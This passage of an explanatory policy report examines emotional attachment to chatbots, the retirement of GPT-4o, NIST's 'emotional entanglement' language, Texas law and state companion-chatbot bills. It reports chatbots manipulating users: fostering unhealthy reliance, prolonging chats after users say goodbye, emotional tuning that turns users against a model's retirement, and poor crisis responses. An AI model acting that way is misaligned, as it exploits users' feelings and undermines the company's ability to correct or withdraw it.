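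| Support | Links from a Reddit moderator | Chief executive acknowledged the feedback | Notice acknowledged frustration but gave no source of support |

OpenAI handled the second withdrawal of GPT-4o better than the first. Its notice contained much of what MG-2.4-001 recommends, including a date, reasons and alternatives. Even so, Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement. Two weeks' warning did not prevent the protest, and it may have given people time to organise. The comparison with August is imperfect, because in February users had reason to think the loss was permanent.

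OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, which it had presented as one of the models that incorporated what people liked about GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 26 days after GPT-4o. Anyone who had got used to GPT-5.1 as a substitute had to adjust to another model.

Developers and determined users could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface for building software on its models. But on February 17 OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version remaining dated from November 2024, so users could not get the GPT-4o of 2025 back through the API.

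For future retirements, OpenAI promised in its January notice only that "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when". It set no minimum notice period and did not commit to helping people who take the loss badly. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations' workspaces turn on selected older models for a limited time if their "workflows rely on a previous model". Omar's employer might qualify for this extra time, but Dana, who has a personal account, would not.

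### Should a company keep an old chatbot running?

The case for continuity is that a company that encourages attachment shares responsibility for what happens when it takes the chatbot away. Lai argues that companies that deliberately create companion-like personas can't treat replacing them as a purely technical matter. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the premise, because relationship-seeking behaviour by the chatbot made people sadder when conversations ended. The argument is strongest against Luka, which offered a romantic partner mode. It is weaker against OpenAI, because many people became attached to ChatGPT while using it for something else. However, OpenAI knew about these attachments by August 2025.

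Keeping a chatbot running, however, can prolong unhealthy attachment. If GPT-4o encouraged unhealthy reliance, as OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5 implies, every extra month gave its users more time to become dependent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. A strict duty of continuity would also make the products that create the most dependence the hardest to withdraw. In later work on AI companionship, Ciriello and Chen want regulators to put human flourishing ahead of engagement.

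This is a serious objection to keeping a harmful model indefinitely, but not a good reason to dismiss the people who protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading #keep4o as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability, but the posts that Lai and Wu studied contain both. Whatever one thinks of Rui, the business owner who lost a creative partner had a practical complaint.

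The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company can owe users a decent ending without having to keep the product running forever. Lai proposes "end-of-life" pathways, such as archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. A company could also close the old model to new users, so that nobody else became attached, and give existing users a fixed end date. If the chatbot were encouraging self-harm, the company would have to act at once, but it could still give users an explanation and a person to contact.

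It is unclear how much notice users should get before a chatbot is shut down. A few months might give attached users time to find other company, or might only make them more dependent before the same loss. The studies of Replika and GPT-4o rely on what people wrote about the change, so they can't show which is more likely. A company planning to retire a chatbot could learn more by surveying a sample of willing users about their mood and social lives before the announcement, at the shutdown and several months later.

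## How later laws and policies took up the term or chose other words

Since 2024, Texas law and at least one compliance catalogue have come to refer to the Profile, but neither requires companies to do anything about emotional entanglement. Legislators seeking rules on attachment to chatbots more often use "emotional dependence" than NIST's phrase. Wording similar to NIST's is weak evidence of its influence. In August 2026, Congress and the Virginia legislature each received a long study of chatbots used as companions, and neither study mentions NIST.

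### A catalogue that copies the phrase

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a catalogue of specific measures, called controls, that a company can adopt and an auditor can check. Its publisher also matches laws and standards to these controls, so that a company can see which requirements it already meets. The SCF's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) lists each of the Profile's suggested actions in NIST's wording, with any matching controls and a score for the strength of each match.

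The catalogue reproduces both NIST actions that mention emotional entanglement, with a few copying errors, but matches neither to a control. GV-1.3-001, on risk tiers, and GV-1.7-002, on decommissioning, both have a score of 0 and the note "No applicable SCF control".

Govern 1.7, the heading above GV-1.7-002, does match a control called "Decommissioning", which is about moving data to new systems or archiving it properly. A company could satisfy that control by archiving its data, without any plan for attached users, and staff who worked only from the list of controls would never see NIST's phrase.

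The actions in the blank rows combine many different factors, which makes them hard to match to a single control. One of them is GV-1.6-003, on what to record in an inventory of AI systems. The blank rows therefore don't mean that SCF's publisher considered attachment and dismissed it.

### How the Texas defence works

In Texas the Profile has some legal weight. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, also known as House Bill 149, took effect on January 1, 2026, and refers to the Profile by its full title. The relevant chapter of the state code, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general. A case would go roughly like this:

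1. The attorney general tells the company in writing which provisions it has allegedly violated.
2. The company has 60 days to fix the violation, document the fix and change its policies. If it does all this, the attorney general can't sue.
3. Otherwise the attorney general can seek $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and up to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.
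4. The company is not liable if it discovered the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of the Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk.

Following the Profile therefore gives a company a defence only if the company also found the problem in its own review. A company has the same protection, whether or not it follows the Profile, if it discovered the violation through testing, through a complaint or by following a state agency's guidelines.

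If a company's internal review finds that an engineer deliberately built a companion character that urges users to hurt themselves, compliance with the Profile could protect the company from a penalty. It would not necessarily protect the company from a bereaved family's negligence claim, because the defence applies only to the state's action under that section of the code.

The law doesn't define what counts as substantial compliance with some 200 voluntary suggestions. A company might follow most of them without considering emotional entanglement, which is only one example within one of the nine factors in GV-1.3-001. The attorney general could reasonably argue that a maker of companion apps can't skip its product's most obvious risk. But that argument could arise only after the company had violated some other part of the law, because Texas doesn't require anyone to prevent attachment.

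The closest prohibition covers developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. A chatbot that told Dana how much it missed her whenever she logged off would not violate this, however dependent she became. Even if a chatbot encouraged an attached user to self-harm, the state would have to show that someone intended it to do so. The chapter also requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but this requirement wouldn't ordinarily cover a companion app.

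One of the Act's stated purposes is to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" of AI, and attachment is arguably such a risk. But a statement of purpose helps courts interpret a law's existing duties and doesn't normally create new ones.

### State laws on companion chatbots

New York passed the first US law specifically on chatbots in 2025, as part of its state budget, and California followed with SB 243. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts about 100 chatbot bills across 34 states in 2026. Governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Several states, including Connecticut, Georgia, Oregon and Washington, modelled their proposals on SB 243. Most of the state laws take effect in 2027 or later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), so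 there is little experience of how they work.

The table compares the two 2025 laws with three proposals, as they stood in August 2026.

| Measure | Status | Systems covered | Main trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Law | AI companions | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | "Reasonable efforts" to detect and address them |
| California SB 243 | Law | Companion chatbots, but not smart speakers or video games | Suicide or self-harm content; a user known to be a minor | A protocol to prevent such content; for minors, no sexually explicit material, notices that the chatbot isn't human, and break reminders every three hours |
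| Virginia SB 796 | Not passed; under study | Most chatbots from operators with at least 500,000 monthly users | Emotional dependence; a mental health crisis | Identify dependence and reduce its risks; give crisis messages and try to notify emergency services |
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Reported by committee | Chatbots generally, with stricter rules for AI companions | A user who is a minor | Verify ages and keep minors off AI companions |
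| KIDS Act (US House) | Passed by the House | Many online services, including chatbots | A user who is a minor | Notices that the chatbot isn't human, crisis resources and break reminders |

As JCOTS describes the New York and California laws, attachment alone doesn't trigger any of their main duties. Dana is an adult and has never mentioned suicide to her chatbot. Both states require some disclosure, so she might see a notice telling her that the chatbot is AI, which she already knows.

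Virginia's SB 796 is the exception. It would have required operators to have systems to detect when a user was becoming emotionally dependent, and to reduce the risks. That requirement is close to the goal of "decreasing risks of emotional entanglement" that NIST dropped before publishing the Profile. The bill would have set penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, and allowed people harmed by a chatbot to sue.

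Such a duty would be hard to carry out well. An operator would probably have to search private conversations to find dependent users. Detectors like those of Nguyen and colleagues could help, but they would wrongly flag many people where dependence is rare. An operator facing daily fines would also have a reason to flag too many users rather than too few.

JCOTS did not recommend this duty. It proposed changing how chatbots behave by default and having companies file an assessment of "emotional and relational" risks with the state's behavioral health department. The assessment resembles NIST's advice to consider psychological impacts when setting risk tiers. But JCOTS doesn't cite NIST, and it could easily have reached the same idea from the research and lawsuits it discusses.

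JCOTS also came closer than NIST to defining the problem. Its description of "emotional dependency or addiction" refers to "deep, sometimes obsessive attachments" that cause grief, anxiety and distress if an update or a glitch changes the chatbot's persona. That fits what many Replika and GPT-4o users described. Yet none of JCOTS's policy options would require a company to give notice before changing or withdrawing a chatbot, and neither would any of the provisions it lists as common to most state proposals. NIST at least raised the issue in GV-1.7-002, though only as a suggestion.

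### Other words for attachment

The bills in Congress differ over whether to define a companion by its purpose or its behaviour. The House version of the CHAT Act would cover software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, therapy or other emotional interaction. The Senate committee's version of the GUARD Act would cover any chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. A chatbot would meet that test if, for example, it kept giving responses that suggest affection or attachment towards the user.

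In the GUARD Act, the chatbot appears to have the attachment, whereas NIST's final definition treats emotional entanglement as something the human experiences. The GUARD Act's approach is easier to enforce because a regulator can find simulated affection in a transcript more easily than a user's feelings. Its weakness is that people also become attached to chatbots that show little affection, such as one that patiently helps someone through a divorce without ever claiming to care about them.

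A definition based on a chatbot's purpose would probably miss most people who use AI for emotional support. JCOTS cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5 percent of these people used a chatbot marketed for companionship. In a survey of British teenagers who used AI companions, 78 percent preferred ChatGPT. JCOTS therefore wants the law to cover all AI chatbots, with exemptions for products that have demonstrated safeguards or built-in limits, such as no memory of earlier conversations.

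The Congressional Research Service lists "emotional dependence or manipulation" among the harms linked to companion chatbots. It suggests that Congress could fund studies lasting more than a year on "emotional dependency" and changes in behaviour. Longer studies would help because most existing trials lasted a month or less.

AI companies use other terms. OpenAI's phrase "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" implies that some reliance is acceptable. Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to have a "warm relationship" with users while making sure they don't see it as more than it is. Google's safeguards for users under 18 are meant to stop its chatbot from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion. Google's rule is the easiest of the three to test because it concerns what the chatbot does, while applying OpenAI's phrase requires deciding how much reliance is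 too much.

### Disclosure and crisis protocols, or limits on design?

Most of the state proposals combine notices that a chatbot isn't human with a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. The case for crisis protocols is strong. JCOTS describes a study that simulated mental health emergencies among adolescents, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 percent of the time and companion chatbots only 22 percent. The better results from general-purpose chatbots show that the problem is at least partly fixable.

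Notices are inexpensive and easy to check, and they may make some users more aware of the risks. But the Congressional Research Service warns that people may start to ignore them and that constant reminders could harm vulnerable users. Many attached users also already know the information in the notices.

Supporters of design limits want to change the chatbot behaviour that encourages attachment. The Congressional Research Service cites a study in which several chatbots tried to keep users talking after the users had said goodbye. Those users stayed longer than users who got a plain farewell. JCOTS recommends making chats easy to leave and showing break reminders every two hours. It also suggests a default chatbot that flatters less and avoids emulated empathy, romance and personal pronouns.

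The main objection to design limits is that the evidence for them is weak. JCOTS acknowledges that little research shows that particular design features cause harm across the population. The trial by Kirk and colleagues linked relationship-seeking behaviour to attachment but not to worse emotional health. The case for design limits is therefore stronger if attachment is itself a harm, and NIST left unclear whether it is.

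Some features are also useful to one person but risky for another. A follow-up question may help Omar complete a tax form but keep Dana talking past midnight. U.S. state laws raise a constitutional problem too, because a court might treat a chatbot's output as protected speech or decide that users have a right to receive it. JCOTS considers it too early to know whether anyone will challenge the laws on these grounds.

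JCOTS rightly doesn't treat these approaches as alternatives. A crisis protocol is for people in immediate danger, while limits on design might prevent years of unwanted dependence in people who never reach that point. Making it easy to leave seems like the best place to start, since it takes nothing away from users who want to stay.

### Protecting minors and leaving adults free to choose

Ten of the laws passed in 2026 have provisions for minors. This is partly because a 2025 White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, which led several states to focus on minors.

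There are also good reasons to give minors more protection, since their impulse control and emotional regulation are still developing. JCOTS describes a study of 318 Reddit posts by teenagers who used Character.AI, some of whom reported obsessive use, lost sleep and withdrawal symptoms. But people who post about a problem are not typical users, and JCOTS found documented harms among adults as well. A law that protected only minors would not help most of the Replika users who grieved in 2023.

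To keep minors out, the GUARD Act would require all users of AI companions, including adults, to have an account and verify their age. That could mean giving identity documents to a company that already holds their intimate conversations. Many age checks are also easy to get around.

JCOTS recommends restrictive default settings that adults can change. Someone who wanted a romantic or emotionally expressive chatbot could create an account and turn those features on. This approach respects Dana's choice, but it may not protect the people at greatest risk, who might be the first to opt in. The defaults would probably do more for people who start with practical tasks and drift into a relationship they weren't looking for.

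### The Profile's status in December 2026

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), on which the Profile is based. A notice on the framework's web page says that a revised version is in progress. It is not clear whether the Profile will change too, or whether a new version would keep the words "emotional entanglement".

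The Action Plan did not tell NIST to remove references to attachment. But it did tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, and one of the two actions that mention "emotional entanglement", GV-1.3-001, also lists the closely related "impacts to information integrity". NIST may therefore have to edit that action for a reason unrelated to attachment. Nothing in the other action, on decommissioning, obviously conflicts with the plan.

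NIST has also begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Its main page on the subject, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified on September 30, 2026, and the description of its illustration still refers to "different areas of AI". A cybersecurity project listed as NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* before a workshop in January 2026 now seems to be NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile* (the NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre). The newer page refers to organisations at any stage of their "SI journey", so the term evidently covers ordinary AI as well as machines that surpass humans.

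The new name needn't change NIST's view of attachment, but the agency's recent work on incidents could leave attachment out. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2 bulletin, lists cyberattacks on SI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as examples of incidents. Dana's attachment fits none of these very well, since the chatbot may be working as its maker intended.

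Any revision of the Profile would also matter in Texas, where the defence depends on the "most recent version" of the document, which the law identifies by its 2024 title. If NIST replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in that title, a court would probably still accept the new document, either as the latest version or as another recognised framework. If NIST removed emotional entanglement from the text, a company relying on the new version would no longer find even a suggestion to consider it.
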